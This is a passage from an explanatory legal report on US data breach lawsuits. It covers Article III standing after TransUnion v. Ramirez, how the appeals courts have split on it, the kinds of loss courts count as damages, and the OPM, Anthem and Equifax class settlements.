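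Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, who had received similar letters from TransUnion in a seven-month period. A jury awarded them more than $7,300 each, over $60 million in total, and the appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

Both sides agreed before the trial that TransUnion had sent potential creditors false warnings about only 1,853 class members during those seven months. The other 6,332 had a warning in their files, but nobody had shown that an outside business saw it. For that reason, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only the 1,853 could sue over the inaccurate files.

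Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Congress can give people a right to sue when a statute is broken, but a plaintiff in federal court must still have suffered a concrete harm from the violation. If a factory pollutes land in Maine, the landowner can sue, but Congress cannot authorize an unharmed person in Hawaii to sue in federal court over the same pollution.

Physical and financial harms are concrete. An intangible harm is concrete if it closely resembles a harm that American courts have traditionally let people sue over. Kavanaugh's examples included damage to reputation, disclosure of private information and intrusion upon seclusion (prying into someone's private affairs). Falsely suggesting to a creditor that someone is a terrorist resembles defamation, so the 1,853 class members whose warnings were sent had a concrete injury. Kavanaugh found no concrete harm from the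 warnings that were not sent, which he compared to an insulting letter left in its author's desk drawer.

The 6,332 also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their warnings at any moment. Kavanaugh answered that someone facing an imminent and substantial risk can seek an order to prevent the harm, but can seek damages only if the risk turned into actual harm or living with it caused a separate harm. He gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and has nothing to sue over if she arrives safely.

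The majority did not decide whether distress at knowing about a risk could be a separate harm, because these plaintiffs had not claimed any distress or shown that they knew about the warnings in their files. Kavanaugh also wrote that the risk was too speculative, so his remarks about damages can be read as an additional reason for the ruling. Lower courts have generally followed those remarks.

Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in dissent that TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the class's warnings in seven months, and asked what percentage would be enough if that was not. Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was speculative to think that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. These are good objections to the finding that the risk was small, but they do less to answer Kavanaugh's point that people should wait to claim damages until something has happened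 to them.

The majority also said that "every class member" must have standing to recover individual damages, which matters greatly when a breach affects millions of people to very different degrees.

*TransUnion* is hard to apply to data breaches because the 6,332 files were still inside the company, while a breach victim's file has been stolen. Kavanaugh compared the files to a defamatory letter kept in a desk drawer. In a breach, a thief has taken the letter, but nobody knows whether the thief will show it to anyone.

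### How the appeals courts applied it to breaches

In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, allowed a former employee, Jennifer Clemens, to sue over a data breach although she had not suffered any fraud. A ransomware gang had stolen employees' records, including Social Security numbers and bank details, and posted them on the dark web, an anonymous part of the internet with markets for stolen data. The judges found her risk substantial because the gang had targeted the data, published it and chosen records that were useful for fraud, none of which had been clear in *Reilly*. She had also spent time and money protecting herself, and this spending and her distress were the separate harm that *TransUnion* required.

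In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, held that two patients of a hacked pharmacy had standing. Someone had filed a false tax return in Alexsis Webb's name. Nobody had misused Marsclette Charley's data, but she had spent time monitoring her accounts. The court reasoned that the fraud against Webb made misuse of Charley's data more likely, and that the time Charley had lost was a harm she had already suffered.

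The Eleventh Circuit was a little stricter in *Green-Cooper v. Brinker International* (2023), which involved payment card data that hackers stole from Chili's restaurants. The hackers had put the data up for sale on a dark web marketplace, which the court treated as misuse in itself. But two of the three named customers could not sue because they had visited their restaurants outside the periods when the hackers were collecting data there. The court told the trial judge to reconsider the class definition, which might have included people whose card data the hackers had accessed but never misused.

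The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, went further in *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023). A hacker had taken the name and Social Security number of Nancy Bohnak, a former employee of the company, but she did not report any fraud or publication of her data. The court held that exposing her data to an unauthorised person resembled the traditional wrong of making someone's private life public. It also counted the time and money she had spent responding to the breach as injuries.

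Two years later the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, let only two of the four plaintiffs sue over a breach at Elephant Insurance. The company's website filled in a driver's licence number when a visitor entered someone's name, address and birth date, and hackers allegedly used it to collect the numbers of nearly three million people. The two who could sue, Jaime Cardenas and Christopher Holmes, said they had found their numbers on the dark web, but the other two, Trinity Bias and Robert Shaw, had not.

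In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company*, Richardson (2025) wrote for a unanimous panel that only Cardenas and Holmes could seek damages. He began with public disclosure of private information, the traditional wrong that the Second Circuit had also used. That law protects people from having private facts released to the public, so it does not cover telling a secret to a few relatives. A listing on the dark web is open to almost anyone with some computer skill, much as a newspaper is. Bias and Shaw had no comparable injury, because hackers who keep a number to themselves have not released it to the public.

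Elephant objected that it had disclosed nothing and was itself a victim of the hack. Richardson answered that standing depends on what happened to the plaintiff, and that a person can lose control of private information no matter who is at fault. The company could still escape liability because it had not disclosed the data, but that question comes later in the case.

The Fourth Circuit took a strict approach to the risk of fraud. For a driver's licence number to harm Cardenas or Holmes, a criminal would have to buy it, combine it with other information about them and use it before the number changed. Richardson held that the chance of all this happening must be more than one in three, and probably a good deal more. He took the figure from *Beck v. McDonald*, a case about a laptop missing from a veterans' hospital, in which the same court had said that a 33% chance of identity theft was far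 too low for standing. Neither plaintiff could meet this test, so they had standing only because of the publication.

Bias and Shaw's other claims of injury also failed. They had spent time checking their accounts, and Shaw reported serious anxiety. The court assumed that lost time and distress can be real injuries, but held that they count only if the harm a person is guarding against is imminent, because otherwise anyone could sue in federal court by worrying about a possible harm.

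These rulings conflict with those of other courts on two points. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, had rejected almost identical claims in *Baysal v. Midvale Indemnity* (2023) because it considered licence numbers neutral and not embarrassing. Richardson replied that tax returns and Social Security numbers are not embarrassing either, yet the law protects them. Courts also disagree about how likely fraud must be before plaintiffs can sue. Richardson acknowledged that plaintiffs like Cardenas and Holmes might have met this requirement elsewhere, but complained that other courts had not worked through the steps between a theft and a fraud.

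Bloomberg Law's *Elephant Insurance Faces Revived Class Suit Over License Hack* (2025) reported that the decision had deepened both splits. The Supreme Court could have resolved them, but the parties settled and the justices dismissed the petition for review in 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026).

The Fourth Circuit is right that judges often assume the steps from theft to fraud without examining them. Its one-in-three minimum is harder to defend. A person with a one-in-four chance of identity theft would have good reason to pay for protection, and most people would say the breach had cost them that money. Richardson seemed aware of the problem. He noted in a footnote that "substantial risk" might depend on the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood, and cited a 1996 D.C. Circuit decision that accepted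 a smaller probability for a more drastic injury. He took no position on this idea, but it could matter more to people endangered by a stolen AI model than to an insurer's customers.

### What decides cases now

Misuse of the stolen data is the strongest ground for standing, but plaintiffs have to describe it in detail and connect it to the breach. In August 2026 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a suit over a cyberattack on Healthcare Interactive, a health technology company. According to Mealey's *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability* (2026), six of the seventeen named plaintiffs had alleged fairly specific harms, but none had adequately tied them to the breach or to information the company held. A plaintiff who reports a fraudulent card charge therefore needs to explain how a thief could have made it with the stolen data.

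Courts have not settled how much misuse of stolen data a plaintiff must show. In April 2026, a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a suit by users of Bitcoin Depot's cryptocurrency machines because the named plaintiff had not alleged any specific misuse of his data (Maatman, Bjork and Garippo, 2026, *Georgia Federal Court Holds That To Establish Article III Standing To Sue*). The Eleventh Circuit had said in the Equifax case that plaintiffs did not need to show actual identity theft if the risk of it was high enough. The two decisions are compatible if the Bitcoin Depot data was less dangerous or the thieves' intentions less clear, but the contrast shows how much more a plaintiff now has to allege than the Equifax plaintiffs did.

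If nobody has committed fraud with the stolen data yet, its publication on a criminal market is the next best evidence of standing. Publication satisfies the Fourth Circuit's test without proof that fraud is likely, and in the Third and Eleventh Circuits it helps show that the thieves mean to profit from the data. Plaintiffs with standing can still lose, however. In May 2026 a federal judge in Michigan accepted that employees of A-Line Staffing had standing after attackers allegedly published their data on the dark web, but dismissed their complaint for failing to state a claim. According to Inside Class Actions' *Standing Found But Negligence Fails* (2026), their negligence claim failed on causation.

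Spending money or time on protection rarely gives a plaintiff standing by itself. It allows plaintiffs who already face a substantial risk to seek damages, but it does not help those whose risk a court considers speculative. This rule prevents people from creating standing by spending money, but it also means that people who respond sensibly to a breach notice may learn years later that their expenses do not count toward standing.

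A breach's resemblance to a traditional privacy wrong matters most when the data is intimate. In November 2026, Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer (2026) reported in *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing* that the court, which covers California and neighbouring states, had found the unauthorised disclosure of sensitive health information sufficient for standing. Under that reasoning, patients could sue even if their records were of no use to a fraudster. Anthem's members would have had more difficulty, because prosecutors did not list diagnoses among the stolen data.

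### Would the OPM plaintiffs have standing today?

The D.C. Circuit would probably still let the OPM damages claims go forward, but for different reasons and perhaps for fewer plaintiffs. In 2019 it relied on the one injury all the plaintiffs shared, the risk of future identity theft. After *TransUnion*, that risk alone supports a request for an injunction but not a claim for damages.

People who had suffered fraud could still sue, because having to deal with a false tax return or a fraudulent new account is a concrete injury under any court's test. Flynn's position would also be reasonably good. *Attias* is still precedent in the D.C. Circuit, and if the risk is substantial, paying for credit monitoring is the kind of separate harm that *TransUnion* allows.

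Where people sue would matter more than it did in 2019. The Privacy Act lets them sue an agency in Washington or where they live, so a federal employee in Virginia could bring the same claim in the Fourth Circuit. Neither the D.C. Circuit nor the Fourth Circuit has ruled on the OPM files since *TransUnion*, so the predictions in the table below are based on their reasoning.

| Person whose file the hackers took from OPM | Standing for damages in the D.C. Circuit | Standing for damages in the Fourth Circuit |
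|---|---|---|
| Someone used the data to commit fraud | Yes | Yes |
| Paid for credit monitoring, no fraud | Probably | Probably not |
| Spent time or felt distress, no fraud | Unclear | Probably not |
| Faced the risk but did not respond to it | No | No |

In the Fourth Circuit, a plaintiff like Flynn would have to show at least a one-in-three chance of identity theft. Across everyone in OPM's investigation files, that would mean more than seven million victims, and the plaintiffs had no evidence of anything near that number. They could fairly reply that the Fourth Circuit's other doubts do not apply to them, because the hackers already had complete profiles without combining them with other data, and nobody can change a birth date. But the plaintiffs would still have to show that the thieves, or someone who got the files from them, would probably use the files for fraud.

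A test based on publication would not help the OPM plaintiffs much, because spies have little reason to publish what they steal. In the Fourth Circuit, most of them would be in the same position as Bias and Shaw, whose numbers only the hackers had. It seems odd that the court's test would let people sue over the publication of a driver's licence number, which reveals almost nothing, but not over a foreign government reading their security clearance files, which can describe their debts, crimes and mental health.

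The plaintiffs might avoid this result by relying instead on intrusion upon seclusion, a traditional wrong that covers prying into private matters even if the person who pries tells no one else. Kavanaugh included it in his list of harms that can be concrete, and Richardson warned that his conclusions about public disclosure might not apply to it. A foreign official reading an employee's psychological history looks much more like intrusion than publication. Plaintiffs in the Second Circuit might not need this argument, because in *Bohnak* the court accepted exposure to a single unauthorised person.

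*TransUnion* would affect the claim against OPM less than the claims against KeyPoint. The Privacy Act already limits compensation to people with proven financial losses, and almost anyone with such a loss also has a concrete injury. Many of the claims against KeyPoint came under state law, which does not always require financial loss, so the ruling could exclude people who might otherwise have recovered something.

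The union would have a fair chance of establishing standing again because it asked for better security rather than damages, and *TransUnion* did not restrict standing for that kind of claim. The plaintiffs in *Holmes* also asked for better security, but the Fourth Circuit refused because they had only asserted that a company hacked once was likely to be hacked again. The union had more specific evidence in the inspector general's continuing warnings. Even with standing, though, the union would still lose on its constitutional claim, which failed for other reasons.

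### Class members who were not harmed

In a class action, the named plaintiffs can have standing while many of the people they represent do not. *TransUnion* requires every class member to have standing to recover damages, but the Court left open whether they must all show it before a judge certifies the class. The timing affects settlements, because a company facing a certified class of 147 million people will probably pay more than one facing only those who can prove an injury.

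The Supreme Court agreed to decide in *Labcorp v. Davis* whether a federal judge can certify a damages class that includes uninjured people. Blind patients had sued the laboratory company because they could not use its check-in kiosks, and Labcorp argued that the class included people who had never wanted to use one. The justices heard the case in April 2025 and dismissed it on 5 June without deciding the question. Justice Kavanaugh, the only dissenter, would have held that a judge cannot certify such a class, because the threat of an inflated award forces companies into expensive settlements.

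Lower courts have since responded in different ways. Greenberg Traurig's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter Spring 2026* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit now requires unnamed members of a damages class to show standing at summary judgment, the stage after certification when a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. The Fourth Circuit has allowed judges to refuse certification earlier, based on the complaint alone, if the complaint shows that individual questions would outweigh the common ones. Breach lawsuits are vulnerable to this early refusal.

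The standing requirement is easier to meet if the class seeks only a court order or declaration, not damages. The D.C. Circuit confirmed in 2026 that one member with standing is enough to certify such a class, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026). Lawyers for breach victims could therefore seek an order requiring better security for everyone and damages for a smaller group, although to get the order they would still have to show that another theft was likely.

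Because Equifax settled, no court had to determine whether each class member had standing. Some of them may never have heard about the breach or spent any time responding to it. At a trial after *TransUnion*, they could have recovered damages only by showing that they themselves had been harmed. The settlement gave them access to credit monitoring because Equifax had agreed to provide it.

### State courts as an alternative

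Article III of the Constitution limits only federal courts, so state courts can hear claims from people whom a federal judge would consider uninjured, even claims under federal statutes. Justice Thomas wrote in his *TransUnion* dissent that the company might regret its victory, because consumers with statutory rights but no concrete harm would sue in state courts and defendants would be unable to move the cases to federal court.

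Companies usually want breach cases in federal court, and the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 lets them move most large class actions there. But the side that wants a federal court must show that the court has power to hear the case, including that the plaintiffs have standing. A company that moves a case must therefore accept that the plaintiffs have an injury, which makes it hard to argue later that they don't. If a federal judge finds no standing in a case that began in state court, the judge normally sends it back there instead of ending it.

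Businesses took seriously the possibility of "no-injury" lawsuits in state courts. A year after *TransUnion*, the Institute for Legal Reform (2022), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's litigation arm, devoted a chapter of a research paper to defending against them.

Plaintiffs who lack standing under *TransUnion* can face obstacles in state court too. Many states have their own standing rules, and Hinshaw's *Navigating Standing Considerations in Data Breach Class Actions* notes that the federal requirements often apply in state court. North Carolina's Supreme Court, by contrast, held in 2021 that the state constitution does not require the factual injury that federal courts demand. But the restaurant chain Bojangles has argued in the state's Business Court that employees suing over a data breach failed to say how it harmed them, according to Law360's *Bojangles Workers Didn't Plead Data Hack Harm,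 Court Told*.

Negligence law has its own requirement of harm, so a plaintiff who has lost nothing may get into a state court and then lose there, unless the state treats the risk of future harm as a loss. Georgia's highest court came close to doing so in 2019, when it revived the lawsuit against Athens Orthopedic Clinic. It held that patients had alleged an injury because the theft of their records put them at an imminent and substantial risk of identity theft. Under that decision, a Georgia plaintiff may do better in state court than in federal court.

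The OPM plaintiffs could not have used this route against the agency, because Congress assigned Privacy Act lawsuits to the federal courts. They could have sued KeyPoint in a state court, but federal law also lets contractors move some cases to federal court if the dispute concerns work they did under a federal officer's direction. Like any other company, KeyPoint would then have had to choose between moving the case to federal court and arguing that nobody had been hurt.

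## Which losses have courts counted as damages?

Courts have most readily counted money that people lost to fraud or reasonably spent protecting themselves. They disagree about whether lost time counts, whether customers overpaid for security they never got, and whether stolen personal data has a monetary value. They have mostly not awarded damages for emotional distress.

To recover money, a plaintiff with standing must also show a loss of a kind that the law behind her claim compensates. A federal employee who worried about her stolen file but spent nothing had standing under the D.C. Circuit's 2019 ruling, but she had no damages to claim from OPM.

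### Why distress does not count under the Privacy Act

The OPM plaintiffs could recover only "actual damages" from the agency, a term the U.S. Supreme Court had interpreted narrowly in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012). In that case, the Social Security Administration had unlawfully given a man's confidential medical information to the Department of Transportation, and he sued for mental and emotional distress. The Court ruled that he could not recover damages for that distress, even though the trial judge had found that the government broke the Privacy Act.

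The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the rule that courts read waivers of the government's immunity narrowly. "Actual damages" could mean only financial loss, or it could include distress, so the Court chose the reading that cost the government less. It also compared the Act with defamation law, in which some plaintiffs must prove "special damages", meaning actual financial loss, before they can recover "general damages" for harms such as distress. The Court thought Congress might have used "actual damages" to mean special damages.

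This interpretation fits poorly with the rest of the Act, which requires agencies to guard against "embarrassment" and "inconvenience" as well as substantial harm. Under *Cooper*, an agency that wilfully lets thieves take someone's psychological history owes no damages for the humiliation. The OPM plaintiff who reported stress after the FBI told her that the Islamic State had her information could not recover for that stress either. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Precludes Recovery for Mental and Emotional Distress* notes that the holding depended on the defendant being the federal government, so a private company cannot rely on it in the same way.

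### What counted as financial loss in the OPM case

Judge Jackson found that only two plaintiffs had losses that counted as damages. One had paid a law firm to close fraudulent accounts, and the other had unauthorised charges on her electricity account. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit accepted four more kinds of loss.

Nine plaintiffs had bought credit monitoring or credit repair services. The judges called such reasonable expenses the "paradigmatic example" of actual damages. OPM argued that these purchases were unnecessary because Congress had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on free protection for the victims. The judges answered that Congress had not provided credit repair and that, before seeing any evidence, they could not assume the free services were as good as the paid ones.

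Seven plaintiffs said that fraudsters had opened accounts or made purchases in their names. Kelly Flynn and her husband discovered two overdue loans, totalling $6,400, that they had never taken out. Jackson had thought such losses insufficient unless the victims also said that nobody had reimbursed them. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, inferring in the plaintiffs' favour that they had not been reimbursed. It also relied on the collateral source rule, which usually lets an injured person recover in full from a wrongdoer even if someone else, such as an insurer, has already paid, so that the wrongdoer does not profit from the victim's insurance.

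The collateral source rule fits an insurance payment better than a fraudulent loan. A lender generally cannot collect from someone whose identity a borrower stole, so OPM could have argued at trial that the lenders lost the $6,400 and the Flynns lost only what it cost them to clear their names.

Flynn and six others had also waited longer for tax refunds because someone had filed false returns in their names. OPM said they had lost nothing, since the Internal Revenue Service pays interest on late refunds. The judges pointed out that this interest is taxable, that a taxpayer who borrows money while waiting cannot deduct the interest on the loan, and that the federal government pays no interest on late state refunds.

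Lillian Gonzalez-Colon spent more than 100 hours sorting out a false tax return and a fraudulent Verizon account, and took time off work to do it. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as damages too. It did not say whether time spent on evenings and weekends would count. Under *Cooper*, it probably would not, unless the plaintiff could show that it had cost her money.

The Privacy Act sets a minimum award of $1,000 for anyone entitled to recover, but the Supreme Court held in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) that a plaintiff must prove some actual damages to qualify. An OPM plaintiff who spent $20 on credit monitoring could therefore recover $1,000 if she also proved that the agency had acted wilfully and that the breach had caused the expense.

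### Paying Anthem for security it did not provide

Anthem's customers had paid the company, so they could claim benefit-of-the-bargain damages, which most OPM and Equifax plaintiffs could not. These damages are the difference in value between what a customer paid for, including promised security, and what she received. On this theory, a customer who doesn't get the security she paid for has lost money even if no one misuses her data.

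Judge Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the theory for both of the consumer-protection claims that survived her February 2016 ruling, one under California law and one under New York law. That May, she also accepted it for contract claims under California law. She compared the insurance to a lease. If a landlord fails to hand over the premises, the tenant can recover the difference between the agreed rent and what the premises were worth.

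Anthem objected that the plaintiffs had not identified any part of their premiums earmarked for data security. Koh replied that California law requires only a reasonable basis for calculating a loss, and that Anthem should not benefit from its own failure to itemise the cost. She distinguished a case against the video game retailer GameStop, where paying and non-paying users had the same privacy policy, so nobody had paid extra for it. Likewise, users of Sony's PlayStation Network had no payment to recover from Sony because the service was free.

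Her reply addresses the amount of the loss better than whether a loss occurred. Few people choose a health insurer based on its encryption, and a customer who knew the truth might have paid the same price. Koh did not have to resolve this at the pleading stage. WilmerHale cautioned that her approach to causation might not carry over to class certification or trial, and the same caution applies to her reasoning about loss.

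The Anthem plaintiffs later argued, when seeking class certification, that their loss was the difference between the objective market value of the insurance with the promised security and its value with inadequate security, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented them. This method suits a class action because it yields a loss for every customer, whether or not they suffered fraud. Kheyfets notes in *Benefit Of The But-For Bargain* that plaintiffs now make such claims frequently. Anthem settled before a trial could test the calculation.

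The theory failed for the New Jersey contract claim. Regulators there approve health insurance premiums, and the state's filed-rate doctrine bars courts from awarding damages that would refund part of an approved premium. Koh acknowledged that judges had called the doctrine harsh, but she had to follow New Jersey law.

Under a related theory, unjust enrichment, a court makes the defendant give back a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. The theory normally applies only where no contract covers the dispute. Koh let three New York plaintiffs pursue it in May 2016 because she could not yet tell whether their contracts covered data security. They had paid premiums through their employers, which connected them closely enough to the insurers. She dismissed the claim of a fourth, Marne Onderdonk, who had not said that she paid anything, but let her try again.

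### Whether stolen data has a price

The Anthem plaintiffs also argued that the theft had reduced the value of their personal information. Koh accepted this argument under New York's consumer-protection statute and under California and New Jersey contract law. For New Jersey she relied partly on *Canessa v. J.I. Kislak*, a 1967 case in which an estate agent had used a family's photograph in its advertising. The court treated the family's names and likenesses as property because the agent had used them commercially.

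Anthem argued that the plaintiffs had to show both that a market existed for their data and that the breach had stopped them from selling it. Koh held that California law did not require both, and added that the complaint described a market anyway, since criminals trade stolen identities for years. Silverman listed the idea that personal data has a value "reflected by prices on the illegal market" among the ruling's "Highlights (or Lowlights?)".

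A California appeals court took the opposite view in 2022 in *Moore v. Centrelake Medical Group*, a lawsuit by patients of a hacked medical group. According to the law firm Severson, the court held that the patients could not rely on a loss in the value of their leaked information because they had not alleged that they ever tried or wanted to sell it. Because *Moore* comes from a state court, it carries more weight on California law than Koh's prediction does.

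*Moore* is also more convincing. The price of a Social Security number on a criminal market measures what a thief can earn from it. The owner still has the number, could not lawfully have sold it to a fraudster, and has lost no sale. *Canessa* is different because the family could have charged the company for its commercial use.

### Credit monitoring and lost time under state law

States differ on whether the most common expenses count as damages. One of the California plaintiffs, Kenneth Coonce, learned of the Anthem breach in March 2015. Five months later someone made unauthorised charges with his debit card number, and he then spent $312 on identity theft protection and credit monitoring. Koh found no California authority against recovering such costs in contract. The *Moore* court went further and accepted the cost of monitoring that a patient bought after being told of a breach.

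New York's consumer-protection statute produced the opposite result. In February 2016 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California followed *Shafran v. Harley-Davidson* (2008), a lost-laptop case in which a federal judge in New York held that the cost of guarding against identity theft is not a compensable injury. Another judge in New York had rejected claims for anxiety and loss of privacy because they too arose only from the possibility of misuse. A New York member of Anthem could therefore seek the value of her data, though that value was uncertain, but not what she had spent on credit monitoring.

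Elizabeth Ames, the only New Jersey plaintiff, had spent "numerous hours" dealing with the consequences of the breach, but no money. Koh allowed her claim for that time, although no New Jersey court had decided the point. Koh relied mainly on decisions about standing, including one in which a customer of the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's had spent time checking his accounts. Those decisions show that lost time can be an injury, but not that a jury may award damages for it, so this part of the ruling has weaker support than the rest.

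### The economic loss rule

A plaintiff with a clear financial loss may still be unable to recover it in a negligence suit. The economic loss rule, which KeyPoint invoked in the OPM case, applies when a plaintiff has suffered no physical injury or property damage, as the National Law Review explains. It keeps disputes about bargains within contract law and limits how far liability can spread from one careless act. The rule is a serious obstacle after a data breach because victims' losses are almost entirely financial. Someone physically injured by a person using a stolen AI model would not face it.

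The rule's effect depends largely on whether the plaintiff had a contract with the defendant. In *Moore* it defeated the patients' negligence claim because their complaint was really that the medical group had broken its contracts with them. Losing that claim mattered less because the patients could still seek contract damages.

People who have no contract with the defendant rely more on negligence claims, and courts have sometimes allowed those claims despite the economic loss rule. Judge Thrash treated Equifax's duty of care as independent of any contract, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. Such a duty can support a negligence claim even for purely financial loss. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania adopted the same principle in *Dittman*, the case about hospital employees' stolen data. These claims depend on the strength of the duty, which *McConnell* weakened in Georgia.

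Some plaintiffs have argued that their losses are not purely economic. In *Bass v. Facebook* (2019), a federal judge in California let a negligence claim proceed because the plaintiff had lost time as well as money. That argument would hurt a plaintiff suing a federal agency, who can recover only economic losses.

Some plaintiffs avoid negligence claims and sue under contracts or consumer-protection statutes, as most of the Anthem plaintiffs did. Judge Koh dismissed the Indiana negligence claim in Anthem for other reasons, so she did not decide whether it was barred by the economic loss rule, which generally prevents plaintiffs from recovering purely financial losses through negligence claims. The rule can also block claims by businesses that lose money through another company's breach. Sonic, a restaurant chain, raised it against banks that had sued after replacing customers' debit cards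 and refunding fraudulent charges.

Sharkey (2017), in *Can Data Breach Claims Survive the Economic Loss Rule?*, treats the question as part of an older debate about whether to control risks through regulation in advance or lawsuits afterwards. Courts that apply the rule strictly leave more of this risk control to regulators.

### Fixed sums under California law

A legislature can avoid these arguments by setting an amount that people may recover without proving a loss. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020, does this for breaches in which thieves take specified kinds of unencrypted personal information because a business failed to maintain reasonable security. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, each victim can recover between $100 and $750 per incident, or actual damages if greater.

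California adjusts these figures for inflation in January of every odd-numbered year, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack. The range has been $107 to $799 since 1 January 2025 (Cole and Ocampo, 2025, *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025*), and the next adjustment is due in January 2027.

If a breach exposed the data of a million Californians, the company could owe between $107 million and $799 million. The plaintiffs would have to prove that its security was unreasonable, and the judge would set the amount within that range based on factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct. The law covers businesses above a certain size, not government agencies, so it would not have applied to OPM. It also exempts health information that HIPAA protects, which might exclude much of the data an insurer like Anthem holds.

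The Equifax plaintiffs sought statutory damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which allows $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations. At the minimum, 147 million people could have claimed $14.7 billion. Judge Thrash dismissed the claim.

### One person's losses under each theory

Suppose a woman in California pays $1,000 a year for an online service. Hackers steal her Social Security number from the company, and she spends $300 on credit monitoring and 10 hours of her free time checking her accounts. Nobody commits fraud in her name. Assume that a court values her time at $25 an hour and that an expert values the missing security at 5% of the subscription price. Assume also that she has standing and can prove that the company's poor security caused the breach.

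| Theory | Most she could claim | Would it succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses | $0 | No, because she has suffered no fraud |
| Delayed tax refund | $0 | No, because nobody has filed a false return |
| Credit monitoring | $300 | Probably, in contract under California law |
| Lost time | $250 | Uncertain; Koh accepted a similar claim under New Jersey law |
| Benefit of the bargain | $50 | Yes, if the company promised security and the expert's figure survives |
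| Value of her data | No clear figure | No, under *Moore*, unless she had wanted to sell it |
| Emotional distress | No clear figure | Probably not, without fraud or physical harm |
| Unjust enrichment | $50 | Only if no contract covers data security, and not on top of the $50 above |
| California statutory damages | $799 | Yes, if the law covers the company and the stolen data |

Her contract claim would probably bring her $350. California's statute could bring her more. She could recover at least her $300, since that exceeds the $107 minimum, and up to $799 if the judge thought the company's conduct serious enough. A separate negligence claim would probably fail under the economic loss rule because she was a customer.

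The amount she could recover would depend on the defendant and the state. If a federal agency had wilfully failed to protect her data, the $300 would qualify as actual damages and the Privacy Act would raise her award to $1,000, whether or not her 10 hours counted. Under New York's consumer-protection statute, she could recover the $50 overpayment and perhaps something for her data, but not the $300 or anything for her time. If she sued an Indiana company for negligence alone, she would recover nothing under Koh's reading of Indiana law.

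Someone who ignored a breach notice would have no actual damages under the Privacy Act, and so would not get the $1,000 minimum. In a California state court, that person could still claim between $107 and $799 under the state's statute.

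## How much did OPM, Anthem and Equifax pay, and did the payments change their security?

The class actions settled for $63 million over the OPM breach, $115 million over Anthem's and $380.5 million over Equifax's. That is between $1.45 and $2.85 for each person whose data the hackers took, though hardly anyone received the average. All three organisations spent more on security after their breaches, but there is little evidence that the lawsuits caused this, because much of the work began before the settlements.

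### The three settlements side by side

The OPM terms in the table come from the settlement agreement, which Judge Jackson approved in the *Final Approval Order and Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2022). The number of people affected and the lawyers' fees are from Government Executive's *Feds claims just 7% of available funds from OPM breach settlement* (2025). For Anthem, the class size is from the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2018), the fee award is from Indiana Lawyer's *Anthem data breach judge OKs huge fee award*, and the claimants' terms are from *Anthem Data Breach*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Record Breach Settlement in Anthem Class Action Receives Judge Approval* describes the security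 changes Anthem accepted. The Equifax figures are from Martin's ruling on the appeal.

| | OPM and KeyPoint | Anthem | Equifax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final approval | October 2022 | August 2018 | January 2020 |
| Fund | $63 million | $115 million | $380.5 million, plus up to $125 million if out-of-pocket claims required it |
| People affected | About 22.1 million | 79,150,325 | About 147 million |
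| Fund per person | $2.85 | $1.45 | $2.59 |
| Terms for claimants | $700 to $10,000, with proof of a financial loss | Two years of credit monitoring or $50; up to $10,000 for documented losses | Credit monitoring or up to $125; up to $20,000 for documented losses; $25 an hour for up to 20 hours |
| Lawyers' fees | $7 million, on top of the fund | $31.05 million, out of the fund | $77.5 million, out of the fund |
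| Required security measures | None | Changes to systems and practices for at least three years | At least $1 billion of spending over five years, with independent audits |

OPM's $63 million averaged $2.85 for each of 22.1 million people, and Equifax's $380.5 million averaged $2.59 for each of 147 million. Anthem's $115 million averaged $1.45 a person using the court's count of the class, or $1.46 using the prosecutors' figure of 78.8 million people. Fees came out of the Anthem and Equifax funds, leaving about $1.06 and $2.06 a person, respectively, before deducting the cost of sending notices and processing claims.

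### Why most of the OPM money went back to the Treasury

The government's $60 million share of the OPM fund came from the Judgment Fund, a Treasury account that pays claims against the United States, and not from OPM's budget, according to the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release of Claims*. The administrator had to spend the $3 million from Peraton, formerly KeyPoint, before using any of the government's money, and any unclaimed money went back to the Treasury.

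Very little of the money reached the victims. By the time Jackson closed the case in December 2024, the administrator had paid about $4.8 million to just over 5,000 people, according to Government Executive, and the Treasury was due to take back $58.2 million. Peraton's $3 million covered most of the payments, so the government spent only about $1.8 million of its $60 million on claims. The government also paid the plaintiffs' lawyers $7 million, more than the victims received in total. The lawyers had asked for more than $8.5 million (Kochman, 2022, *$8.5M In Attorney Fees Sought In 2015 OPM Hack Suit*).

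People who were paid received about $950 on average, compared with the $2.85 they would have received from an equal split. The parties could offer that much because they had limited the class to people with financial losses. In their *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for an Order Granting Preliminary Approval*, the plaintiffs' lawyers noted that the $700 minimum payment was 70% of the Privacy Act's $1,000 minimum award. They compared it with settlements under other privacy laws, in which claimants had received $345 from Facebook and less than $40 each for unwanted calls.

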